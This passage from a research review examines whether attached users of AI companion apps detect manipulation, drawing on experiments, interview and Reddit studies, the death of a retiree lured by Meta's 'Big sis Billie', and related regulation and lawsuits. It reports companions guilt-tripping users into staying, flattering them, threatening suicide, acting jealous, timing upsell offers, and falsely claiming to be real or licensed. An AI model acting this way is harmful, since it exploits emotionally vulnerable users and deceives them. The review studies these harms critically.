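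Learning about manipulation afterward doesn't seem to undo all of its effect. When the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim at the end of the study, people who had not used DISARM thought less of the advice than before, but they still rated it more highly than DISARM users did.

Unlike a real product, DISARM didn't have to detect manipulation, because its warnings were based on the tactic the chatbot chose before writing each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The two researchers who checked the messages in the experiment with the barking dog agreed much more, probably because the manipulation there was cruder. A warning system is most likely to make mistakes about subtle manipulation, which is the kind users most need help with.

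None of these experiments tested how warnings affect people's response to good advice. DISARM users always talked to a manipulative chatbot, so they were right to distrust it. If they would have distrusted an honest one just as much, the warnings changed their response bias but not their sensitivity. General trust in AI fell during the study whether or not people had used DISARM. A companion user who became suspicious of everything would be harder to manipulate, but might also ignore a companion that urged them to see a doctor.

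### If awareness and resistance come apart

Noticing manipulation helps protect people from it, but how much depends on what they notice and when. People resisted most when they knew the chatbot's aim and could apply that knowledge while it was trying to influence them. Knowing only that it was an AI did not help, and even people who correctly judged that it was behaving badly did not always end the conversation.

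An experiment on attachment that only counted flagged messages could miss users who recognize manipulative goodbyes as often as anyone else but stay anyway. Researchers need to record both what each person recognizes and what they do next.

Noticing manipulation only partly protects people, which also strengthens the case for changing the chatbot. Training people to recognize a tactic doesn't necessarily improve their judgment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which lessons about emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but didn't help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. A companion that answers "goodnight" with "goodnight" protects everyone, including people who would never have noticed the manipulation and people who would have noticed but stayed out of politeness. Flourish shows that a companion app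 can do this.

None of these studies selected participants for attachment. Most participants were paid, had first used the chatbot minutes earlier, and lost nothing by believing that it was manipulating them. The statement of purpose made people feel about 5 points colder toward the chatbot on a 100-point scale. Someone who loves an AI companion would lose far more by believing such a statement, and motivated inaccuracy might lead them to dismiss it.

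The hint had a similar effect after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but De Freitas and colleagues did not test longer conversations. Guilt might depend more on the user's bond with the chatbot. It did not explain why people kept chatting in these experiments, which the researchers had expected because people have little reason to feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they have just met. "Please don't leave, I need you!" was among the least effective and most resented replies. A user who has looked after a companion for a year might find it touching and stay.

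## What users of companion apps notice, excuse and miss

Researchers have studied people with real bonds to a companion mostly through interviews, online posts and conversations they agreed to share. Nobody tested these users on messages known to be manipulative or innocent, so we know much more about their bonds than about their ability to detect misbehavior. The studies do show how users interpreted the misbehavior they noticed, and sometimes what they overlooked.

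### An insecure boyfriend

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Some had used companion apps and others general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ten of the relationships were ongoing. Thirteen people also shared chat histories, but all except one chose which excerpts to share, so the study mainly covers behavior that users remembered or thought worth showing.

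Users often noticed that a companion was pressuring them but attributed the pressure to its personality. One woman's companion kept asking whether she loved it or was only there because it met some need of hers. She repeatedly swore that she loved it, and thought that "deep down he was really insecure". She had a reason to ignore its unprompted messages, because she suspected they were partly "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting", but she also thought that a companion might feel alive only while its user was talking to it, which was a reason to answer.

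Seeing a companion as an insecure partner can change what a user flags as manipulation. An insecure partner who begs for reassurance isn't scheming, so the user could describe the pressure accurately and still say it isn't manipulative.

She didn't excuse everything. During an imagined lecture, the companion, playing the professor, became fixated on a male student sitting next to her, which she found "completely unreasonable". It also kept steering conversations toward sex. When she objected, they argued, and it told her sexuality was part of its nature. Although she judged the behavior wrong, she stayed in the relationship, which had lasted more than a year.

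After another woman's companion reacted jealously to her real boyfriend, she began misleading it by calling him "my boy best friend". When she visited his city, the companion sent notifications asking where she was and telling her "I could be better". She disliked this, but she too was still in a relationship with the companion when the researchers interviewed her.

In the most serious case, a 21-year-old started a relationship on Character.AI with a character that another user had based on a book. She didn't know that the character in the book had a mental illness. It seemed like a gentleman at first, but later it insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. She judged this behavior wrong and tried to break up, and it said that it would kill itself if she left. She did leave, but although she knew that "it's not a real person", the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid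 to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker treat the threat as part of a wider pattern in which companions are designed to hold on to users. But they didn't examine any company's instructions or training, and the model may have been playing a character with a mental illness. The threat was misbehavior either way, because a threat can manipulate someone even if nobody planned it.

Users were least likely to object when a companion made the relationship more intense. One woman's romance with an AI began after it wrote her an essay that included a line thanking its "human partner". She asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she agreed. Another user put himself and his companion in separate rooms in a scene, and the companion climbed into his bed. The researchers count both as attempts to escalate the relationship, but neither user seems to have seen anything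 wrong. These could be manipulation the users missed or advances they welcomed, depending on whose judgment one accepts.

### Seeing through it and giving in

A user who notices one kind of misbehavior may still be susceptible to another. One woman in the study had noticed that quarrels with her AI boyfriend made money for the company. He would angrily block her, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. But when she told him that she gave up easily, he replied that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. She accepted this flattery, which led her to trust him more and ask for his judgment more often.

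*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) describes a user whose companion would say things like "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful chat. The user found these lines forced. They sometimes comforted the companion and sometimes pressed a button that replaces the reply with a new one. Pressing it made them feel bad, "like I've just erased or ignored what she said".

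In the experiments on goodbyes, guilt did not explain why people kept talking to a chatbot they had just met. This user, who had an ongoing relationship with a chatbot, felt guilty about deleting a single sentence, even though they thought it was out of place. This is only one person, but the case fits the idea that guilt becomes a stronger pressure as a bond develops.

Another user noticed that Google's Gemini was flattering them and thought it "knew how to flatter you without making it obvious". When they asked whether it had noticed all the compliments it was paying them, Gemini flattered them again, replying that it was being "totally objective" and that the user really was good.

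(These examples probably come from the same interviews as *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, since several of the stories match. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) also describes 16 people in the same age range, 12 of whom kept diaries while one shared a full log. Readers should therefore treat the three papers as evidence from one small group, not three.)

Older evidence also shows users staying with a companion despite harm. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analyzed 582 posts about mental health that 500 Replika users wrote on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. Many of these users described harm, so they had noticed that something was wrong. The researchers use "emotional dependence" for a pattern in which people kept pursuing the relationship despite describing how it harmed their mental health.

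"Too human and not human enough" argues that emotional dependence on Replika differs from ordinary dependence on technology because users felt that Replika had needs and emotions of its own, which they had to look after. Some put those needs before their own. Leaving a companion that seems to need them can feel like abandoning someone, even when it makes them miserable, a worry people are unlikely to have about quitting a game.

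Replika at that time combined scripted dialogue with a version of GPT-3, a much weaker language model than today's, so its particular failures are outdated. The feeling of being needed seems to have persisted as the technology changed, because the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed also described it.

### Complaints about coldness

Interviews miss whatever users have forgotten or never noticed, but complete conversations can reveal some of it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* analyzes 114 conversation histories from 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, excluding histories that were only storytelling. Three to five people coded each history for signs that the user relied too heavily on the chatbot and for harm that arose from the relationship. They coded mainly what users wrote, not whether the chatbot had deceived or manipulated them.

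The researchers found at least one behavior related to overreliance in 63.2% of the histories and observable harm in 10.5% (12 histories). The first figure includes some fairly mild behavior. The most widespread behavior was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and one of the researchers' examples is a user who asked a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of the behaviors, and five histories contained about 60% of those messages.

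Many of the histories may also be too short to show an established bond. Half of the 63 people with usable timestamps had histories that covered a few hours at most. In one of the 12 cases of harm, the person had just met the chatbot and turned down its offer of friendship.

Deference is the behavior most relevant to judgment. In 13 of the histories, users deferred to the chatbot on an emotional question, such as whether they were overthinking a worry about a relationship. One man asked whether he should keep living as he was and whether to contact a girl he liked. A woman asked for advice about her boyfriend and said she would hold the chatbot responsible if they broke up and everything went badly. Although she deferred to it, she had evidently considered that its advice might be wrong.

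When the chatbot repeatedly attributed the same woman's problems to her own emotional patterns, she told it that she felt blamed and didn't need rescuing. She still kept confiding in it and asking for its advice.

There is much less evidence that companions weaken users' confidence in their own judgment. The coders found undermined self-trust in two histories and undermined confidence in one. To illustrate uncertainty about one's own judgment, the paper quotes a woman who asked whether repeating the same mistakes made her a bad person. She might have asked a friend the same thing, and she may have had such doubts long before she used a chatbot. But the coders could find this harm only if users put it into words, and someone who has stopped trusting their own judgment might just ask more questions without saying why.

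Users in these histories complained mostly that the chatbot had failed them as a partner or friend. One missed the poems and flowers that a companion used to send. A man who had just told Replika about his wife's affair was furious when it asked for his name, and demanded that it pretend to be "human for once". These users were quick to notice indifference, but that gives them little protection against a companion that flatters them or begs them to stay, because it appears to care a great deal.

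### What Replika users posted

The largest collection of companion misbehavior comes from Reddit posts made between March 2017 and March 2023. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) analyzed the 35,390 Replika excerpts mentioned earlier, which 10,149 users had posted. Most were screenshots of a few messages, with any comments the user had added. The researchers classified 29.3% of the excerpts as containing harmful behavior by Replika.

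| Type of harmful behavior | Share of harmful excerpts | Example | User's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Forces a kiss in a roleplay | Tells it to stop |
| Breaking the rules of a relationship | 25.9% | Changes the subject after hearing that the user's daughter was bullied | Calls the reply inappropriate |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | Says the French Open is a golf tournament | None shown; the user had said they didn't know |
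| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calls the user a failure | Swears at it |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Offers cannabis on an imagined date | Plays along |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Says it sneaked into a house and used a hidden camera | Is shocked |

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the categories, so the examples can't show how users usually reacted. They do illustrate that a user can recognize an insult without outside knowledge, but has to know whether the French Open is tennis or golf to recognize a wrong answer about it.

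Manipulation made up only 3.5% of the harmful excerpts. In one, a user told Replika they didn't have enough coins to buy it a necklace. Replika said it wanted one, and the user promised to try to make it work. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a product pushing a purchase, but the user seems to have thought their companion wanted a present. Users who don't recognize such a message as manipulation have no reason to complain about it, and researchers will see it only if the user posts it for some other reason. The low share may therefore mean manipulation was rare or that users seldom noticed it.

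Zhang and colleagues distinguish actual harm, where the user reported harm or expressed feelings such as anger or fear, from potential harm, where the user gave no such sign but the behavior could have bad consequences. This roughly separates misbehavior users noticed from misbehavior only the researchers noticed, though a user who stayed silent may have noticed and not cared, or found it funny. They don't report how many cases fell into each category.

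The overall rate is uncertain too. Human coders found harm in 454 of the 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts they read, or 23%. GPT-4o coded the rest, and the published totals imply that it labeled almost 30% of them harmful, so it probably had a lower threshold for harm than the human coders. Some users had also provoked the behavior they posted. In one popular challenge, they gave Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. Such testing is a sort of vigilance, but the resulting screenshots are weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

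Replika has changed a lot since 2023, so these shares don't describe the current app. Companions built on newer models are less likely to call golf and tennis the same thing. If obvious mistakes become rarer but companions still use affection to pressure users, users will have fewer of the clues that make them suspicious.

### Feeling steered

People can sense that a chatbot is directing a conversation even when it doesn't blunder. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion they had built for the study. Participants didn't know at first that Day had a goal for each conversation. In interviews afterward, the researchers gradually revealed Day's instructions, its notes about the participant and its goals.

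Participants noticed the steering when it affected the flow of the conversation. Some felt "pushed" when Day kept asking how something had made them feel. When it said it was bored and wanted a new topic, they felt it was taking over. One participant said it had "a mind of its own". Users can notice steering without knowing its goal, and those who attribute it to a strong personality may never ask whose purpose it serves.

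Learning about Day's goals made some participants feel more in control and left others disenchanted. Someone who loves a companion might fear that disenchantment and prefer not to know the companion's goals. The study can't test this, because its participants met Day through the research and spent only about three and a half hours each talking to it. Day's goals also weren't necessarily harmful, so participants who noticed them hadn't necessarily noticed misbehavior.

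A big advantage of this design over interviews about commercial apps is that the researchers knew what the chatbot was trying to do. If they asked each participant to guess its goal before revealing it, they could measure how often people recognize a hidden aim.

### A man who asked whether it was real

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef, left his home in New Jersey to meet "Big sis Billie", a woman who was actually a chatbot that Meta had created and made available on Facebook Messenger. While hurrying to catch a train in the dark, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed these events for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with his family and a transcript of his chats.

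The transcript shows that Wongbandue had doubts. He first treated Billie as a sister, and when the chatbot said it had stronger feelings, he suggested that they wait and meet first. When it then proposed a meeting, he asked whether it was kidding, and then repeatedly whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It later gave him an address in New York and a door code.

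He therefore noticed that something might be wrong and tried to check, but he asked only the chatbot, which falsely told him it was real. This supports the view that a chatbot's conduct matters more than the user's bond with it. His daughter thinks he would probably have stopped believing in the woman if the chatbot hadn't said it was real. Horwitz reports that Meta's internal rules did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters were still telling users this.

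Meta did disclose that Billie was an AI. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, but a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to its profile picture. In the experiment with AI labels, almost everyone knew that they were talking to an AI, with or without a label. But a few people, like Wongbandue, don't know, and they may need a clear label the most.

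His cognitive impairment is a strong alternative to attachment as an explanation for why he overlooked the label, believed the address and ignored his family's warnings. He had never fully recovered his mental focus after a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighborhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. He told the chatbot about the stroke and said he was confused. He was clearly infatuated, but the whole transcript is only about a thousand words long and contains little evidence of a bond that had formed over time and then impaired his judgment.

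His family noticed the danger but couldn't stop him. His wife thought someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She and their daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't prevent his father from leaving. But the family didn't read the messages until the next day, when the daughter recognized that Billie was an AI. Other people can help in this way only if the user shows them the conversation, and people seldom show flirtatious messages to their family.

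### Whose experiences researchers see

People who complain about a companion's misbehavior have, by definition, noticed it, so a study based on their complaints will make users look more observant than they are. It can also misrepresent the difference between attached users and others. Suppose that 1,000 attached users and 1,000 casual users each receive one manipulative message.

| Invented users | Notice the message | Share of those who post about it | Complaints |
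|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attached | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| 1,000 casual | 400 | 3% | 12 |

Attached users are half as likely as casual users to notice the message, but they post two and a half times as many complaints because they are more likely to join a forum about their companion. Complaint counts could also exaggerate the difference in noticing. If attached users kept quiet out of loyalty or embarrassment and the two posting rates were reversed, attached users would post 6 complaints and casual users 60, so a twofold difference would look tenfold.

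The studies of companion users all have samples that may not be representative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who post on Reddit may have had unusual experiences. Laestadius and colleagues found their posts by searching for words such as "depressed", "lonely" and "suicidal", so they can't show how common harm is among users in general. Chen and Hiniker contacted some people because they had posted publicly about their relationships, and note that stigma may have affected who took part and what they said.

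Donated transcripts are better evidence than complaints, since people can donate their conversations without having complained about a chatbot. But *From Reliance to Overreliance* drew its chat histories from a survey of 303 people, of whom only 167 agreed to share any data. Those who refused may have had the most to hide, and people who noticed misbehavior early and quit are probably missing too.

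Chatbot conversations are usually private, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are instead reading court documents and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). They suspect that growing attachment could make people more susceptible to harmful suggestions, but that is hard to test with either source. Lawsuits overrepresent cases that ended in serious harm, and an artificial user can't show what a person would have noticed.

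A more direct study would recruit companion users without telling them it was about manipulation, and collect their complete recent conversations. Researchers would mark the manipulative messages, and each user would separately judge a mix of those messages and innocent ones from their own history. Comparing the two sets of judgments would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for every user, including those who had never complained. Users might still judge a message more critically when a researcher shows it to them than they did when their companion sent it.

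## What enforcement against companion apps assumes about users

Regulators and judges apply laws that depend on assumptions about how well users detect manipulation, though they don't measure this ability. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm.

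A deception case fits well if attachment stops users from noticing that a companion is manipulating them, but badly if they notice and stay. If they stay, a regulator would have to show that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm by leaving, and the company could answer that they only had to delete the app.

None of the cases below produced a finding that attachment had impaired a user's judgment. Most of the accusations never reached a trial, and the one large fine was for breaches of data protection law.

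### Replika in Italy

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked Replika there. According to JD Supra, the order followed press reports that the app put minors and emotionally vulnerable people at risk.

That risk gave the Garante a reason to act quickly, but its legal power to do so came from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision in which it later fined Luka, lists suspected breaches of the rules on lawful processing, children's consent, sensitive data and data protection by design. The Garante was also concerned that Replika gave replies unsuitable for minors and other vulnerable people. None of these grounds depends on whether users could recognize such replies as unsuitable.

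In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block on six conditions. Five concerned privacy or keeping minors out. The sixth was a plan to let users mark replies as inappropriate so that Replika would not repeat them. The plan works only if users notice a bad reply and object to it. It might reduce insults, but a user who mistakes a guilt trip for affection won't mark it.

Feedback from attached users could make a companion worse. Luka told the Garante that it used people's reactions to replies to improve its model, and the possible reactions included "love" and "offensive". If users react with "love" when Replika begs them to stay, the model may learn to beg more often.

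The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's English summary, *AI*, lists only violations of data protection law. Until the 2023 block, Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, and its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka said minors were not allowed to use the app but had no age checks, and the checks it added later were still deficient. Luka challenged the fine in court, and the case was still pending in May 2026.

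These findings matter for children's safety and for privacy, but they are not evidence about whether adults who loved Replika could tell when it was manipulating them. The 2023 order also led to the removal of erotic roleplay, which upset many adults outside Italy, where the order did not apply. A regulator that treats a companion only as a data-processing service can overlook how much a sudden change may hurt users attached to it.

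### Complaints to the FTC

In January 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and two other advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company that makes Replika. *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) describes their allegations that Replika's advertising promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research and used testimonials from people who did not exist. If the allegations are true, the advertising misled people before they had bonded with a companion, so it would be deceptive regardless of how attachment affects their judgment.

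They made a more ambitious accusation about Replika's design, alleging that its human-like features "deceive users into developing unhealthy attachments". They therefore treat the attachment itself as a result of deception. This is hard to reconcile with the interviews in which users described their companion as software and loved it anyway. Human-like features can make people attached without deceiving them.

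The groups' specific examples don't depend on users believing something false either. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports allegations that companions sent users blurred "romantic" images that opened an offer to buy the premium version when clicked, and that they suggested upgrading at especially emotional or sexual moments. Users can easily see that a pop-up with a price is a sales pitch. They are more likely to miss the timing, because they would have to compare many conversations to notice that the offers come when they are most likely to accept.

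Chow also reports that Replika boasted in advertisements that users forget they are talking to an AI. Users can forget this for a while without believing that a person is typing, just as people forget that they are watching actors. But a company that advertises this effect can't easily argue that its users always remember what they are talking to. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had said in 2024 that no company can account for everything people say in a chat, and that better technology had brought great progress.

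In another complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America and about 20 other groups asked for an investigation of platforms that host characters that play therapists. They alleged that the characters falsely claimed to be licensed and that the platforms did too little to warn users. In a press release quoted by 404 Media, Ben Winters of the federation accused the companies of releasing products with inadequate safeguards to maximize engagement.

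A notice that the therapist is an AI corrects only part of this deception. Users who know that software writes the replies may still think the claimed license means clinicians checked the advice.

Neither complaint obliged the FTC to act. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka was not among them. The orders were part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, so they were not accusations of breaking the law.

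In announcing the study, the FTC said chatbots generally communicate like a friend or confidant, which may prompt some users, especially young ones, to trust and form relationships with them. This explanation doesn't assume that users mistake the chatbot for a person. The FTC also asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they inform users and parents of risks. In a separate statement, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak mentioned reports that employees might have warned companies they were not doing enough to protect young users.

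The FTC had still not published its report in June 2026. The report will also inform the agency's enforcement strategy, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). The FTC has since investigated OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over AI risks more generally (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*).

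The FTC had gone further against Snap. In January 2025 it referred a complaint to the Justice Department over the risk that Snap's chatbot, My AI, posed to children, according to EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025). The FTC said it had reason to believe that Snap was breaking the law or about to do so. But it gave no details of its investigation, so the referral doesn't show what it thought children were failing to notice.

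In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that could apply to a companion's hidden aims. Keith Fentonmiller, who opposes it, writes in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that AI developers would probably be engaging in deception if they steered a model toward objectives users don't expect. They could avoid liability by disclosing this clearly and conspicuously. The proposal concerns chatbot accuracy in general, but developers who train a companion to keep people online are also steering it toward an objective users may not expect.

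Such a disclosure might help more than a label that only identifies a chatbot as an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, it was the statement of the chatbot's purpose that reduced persuasion. Fentonmiller objects mainly on constitutional grounds. He argues that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects, and that the agency has not identified any deceived consumers.

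### The death of Sewell Setzer

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. The judge had to accept them as true when deciding whether the case could proceed, so they are not findings.

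Garcia alleged that her son had become addicted to Character.AI within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with her and couldn't go a day without her, and that they both became depressed when apart. This resembles separation distress. The character asked him to stay faithful and not to encourage other women's romantic interest.

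The people around him noticed something was wrong, but not what. His parents saw him withdraw and give up basketball, and they took him to a therapist, who did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he could come home to her right then, and its reply urged him to. He died shortly afterward.

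It is unclear whether Garcia's son thought the character was real. Garcia alleged that, like many children his age, he was not mature enough to understand that it wasn't. But Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that the boy knew it was not a person. The messages in the court's order don't settle the question. In them, he called the world he was in cruel and wrote about getting back to the character. He may have believed he could, wished he could, or been playing a part, since he often wrote as a character himself.

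The deception claim was narrower. According to Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025), it rested on chatbots that insisted they were licensed mental health professionals. Setzer had used a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Garcia also alleged that many characters insist they are real people when users ask. A child who asks has noticed a reason to doubt that the character is real, and the answer removes that doubt.

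In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the surviving claims included wrongful death and a violation of Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The judge dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

The ruling on product liability is the most relevant to attached users. The judge held that Character.AI counts as a product when the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from the ideas its characters express. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages, giving users no way to report problems, and giving characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Garcia could sue over these defects without proving that her son had been fooled. If human mannerisms make an app dangerously hard for a child to leave,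 they do so even when the child knows a machine produces them.

On negligence, the judge rejected Garcia's argument that the company's control over the app gave it a duty like a hospital's duty to a patient in its custody, but accepted her argument that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. Garcia alleged that they knew of the danger, partly because Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a language model's text. Her theory was therefore that the defendants could expect people to misjudge the chatbot and should have designed it accordingly.

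The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects what the characters say. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech, so the question may come up again if lawmakers try to restrict what companions say to users.

The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had deceived Setzer or caused his death. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms. Settlements can compensate families and push companies to change, but they leave the allegations about users' judgment untested in court.

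### State lawsuits and the sale of Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that it had endangered children and misled the public about its app's safety. The second allegation, like the Replika advertising complaint, concerns what the company told people about its product. Parents who trust a company's safety claims have less reason to look at their child's conversations.

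Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, a general chatbot company, in September 2026, accusing it of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The state asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors. Such a ban would protect minors whether or not they would notice bad advice, but it would also take away any help they get from the chatbot.

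Character.AI ran out of money while states and foreign regulators were still investigating it and private lawsuits were pending. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company. States can usually continue to enforce consumer protection law, but they can't simply collect money from the company while the bankruptcy case is open.

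On December 2 the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the app, the brand and the AI models at auction. The winning bid was more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash. Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims, presumably ones the company holds against others rather than those of injured users. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the court would decide on December 7 and 8 whether to approve the deals.

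Buyers can often acquire a bankrupt company's assets free of claims against it. If Character.AI's assets were sold this way, people who say it harmed them might have to compete with other creditors for the proceeds. Someone who takes years to recognize that a companion manipulated them could find that the company has little money left to pay them.

The sale also includes 21 million user accounts, as The News International reports in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026), but not children's data (HWSW, *A gyerekek adatain kívül mindent kiárusított a Character.AI*). In November, Rijo found that the company's standard sale contract left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for users' data (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The buyer's agreement depended on moving users' chats without asking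 for their consent again (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026).

A request for consent would have given users a chance to notice that their companion was getting a new owner. Even a very observant user can't learn this from the companion's messages, which may stay the same. The new owner could also learn from old chats which appeals a user had given in to, and no user can tell from a conversation whether the owner is using the chats that way.

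### What the reminder laws require

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to tell users that a companion is not human, but in different circumstances.

| Duty, as passed in 2025 | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is not human | For all users at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough | If a reasonable person could think it was human, and for all users the company knows are minors |
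| Repeated reminder | For all users, at least every three hours of continuing use | For known minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Suicidal users | A protocol for referring them to crisis services | A protocol for referring them to crisis services |
| Who can enforce it in court | The state attorney general | Anyone the violation injures |
| Penalty or damages | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

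California's rule for adults treats disclosure as a way to correct a mistake, so it requires a notice only if a reasonable person would think the companion was human. New York requires the notice even for users who know the companion isn't human, which makes more sense if lawmakers worry that users lose sight of this during a long conversation.

Many conversations will end before the three-hour reminder appears. Character.AI users reportedly average a little more than an hour a day, so a typical user in New York would see the opening notice but seldom the reminder. The heaviest users, who may be the most attached, would see it more often, but usually not while a companion is manipulating them. In the experiments on goodbyes, companions pressured people to stay when they tried to leave after only 15 minutes.

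Mills points out that Californians can sue under SB 243 without waiting for a regulator. This helps only if someone notices the violation and is willing to sue, and someone who loves the companion may not be willing. A missing reminder is at least easy to prove. Neither law, as passed, prohibits a companion from begging a user to stay, so a user who could prove that it did would still need another legal basis to sue.

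Other states have followed. By June 2026, at least seven states, including California, Idaho, Oregon, Washington, Connecticut and Colorado, had specific restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors (MLex, 2026). *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that state legislators had introduced almost 100 chatbot safety bills by August. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose argues that many of the bills copy approaches that have not worked for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans.

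Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Like California's rule for adults, this requirement addresses confusion about what the companion is.

### Reminders for people who already know

Some people do need to be told that a companion isn't human. A prominent notice might have kept Thongbue Wongbandue at home if the chatbot could not contradict it or push it off the screen. Such a notice could also protect children who believe a character's claim to be human.

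The harms alleged in most of these cases don't depend on users mistaking the companion for a person. People can buy an upgrade at an emotional moment, stay up late to comfort a companion or give up a friend it acts jealous of, even when they know it is software. Like the participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, these users already know what a reminder would tell them. The reminder also omits information that might help, such as the fact that a company profits when they stay.

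Defenders of reminders can reply that users may know they are talking to a chatbot without keeping it in mind. The FTC is concerned that a friendly manner prompts trust, and an interruption might weaken that trust even in someone who was never confused. It might also give a user who has been chatting for three hours a moment to stop. The reply is plausible, but the label experiment tested it only on people who had just met the chatbot. An attached user has had months to get used to the contradiction between what the companion is and how it feels to them, and might close a reminder without thinking about it.

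Reminders also have practical advantages. They cost little, and a company can't easily claim not to know how to comply. They are probably easier to defend under the First Amendment than rules about what a companion may say, because they only require a company to state a fact. Both states also require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, so a fair assessment of either law has to consider more than the reminder.

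Critics worry that reminding users that a companion isn't human could hurt the people the reminders are meant to protect. A lonely person who turns to a companion because nobody else is listening could feel more alone or ashamed when told that nobody is listening there either. The risk is greatest for someone in a crisis. A user who already imagines being reunited with a companion somewhere else could take the reminder as one more sign that they can't be together in this life.

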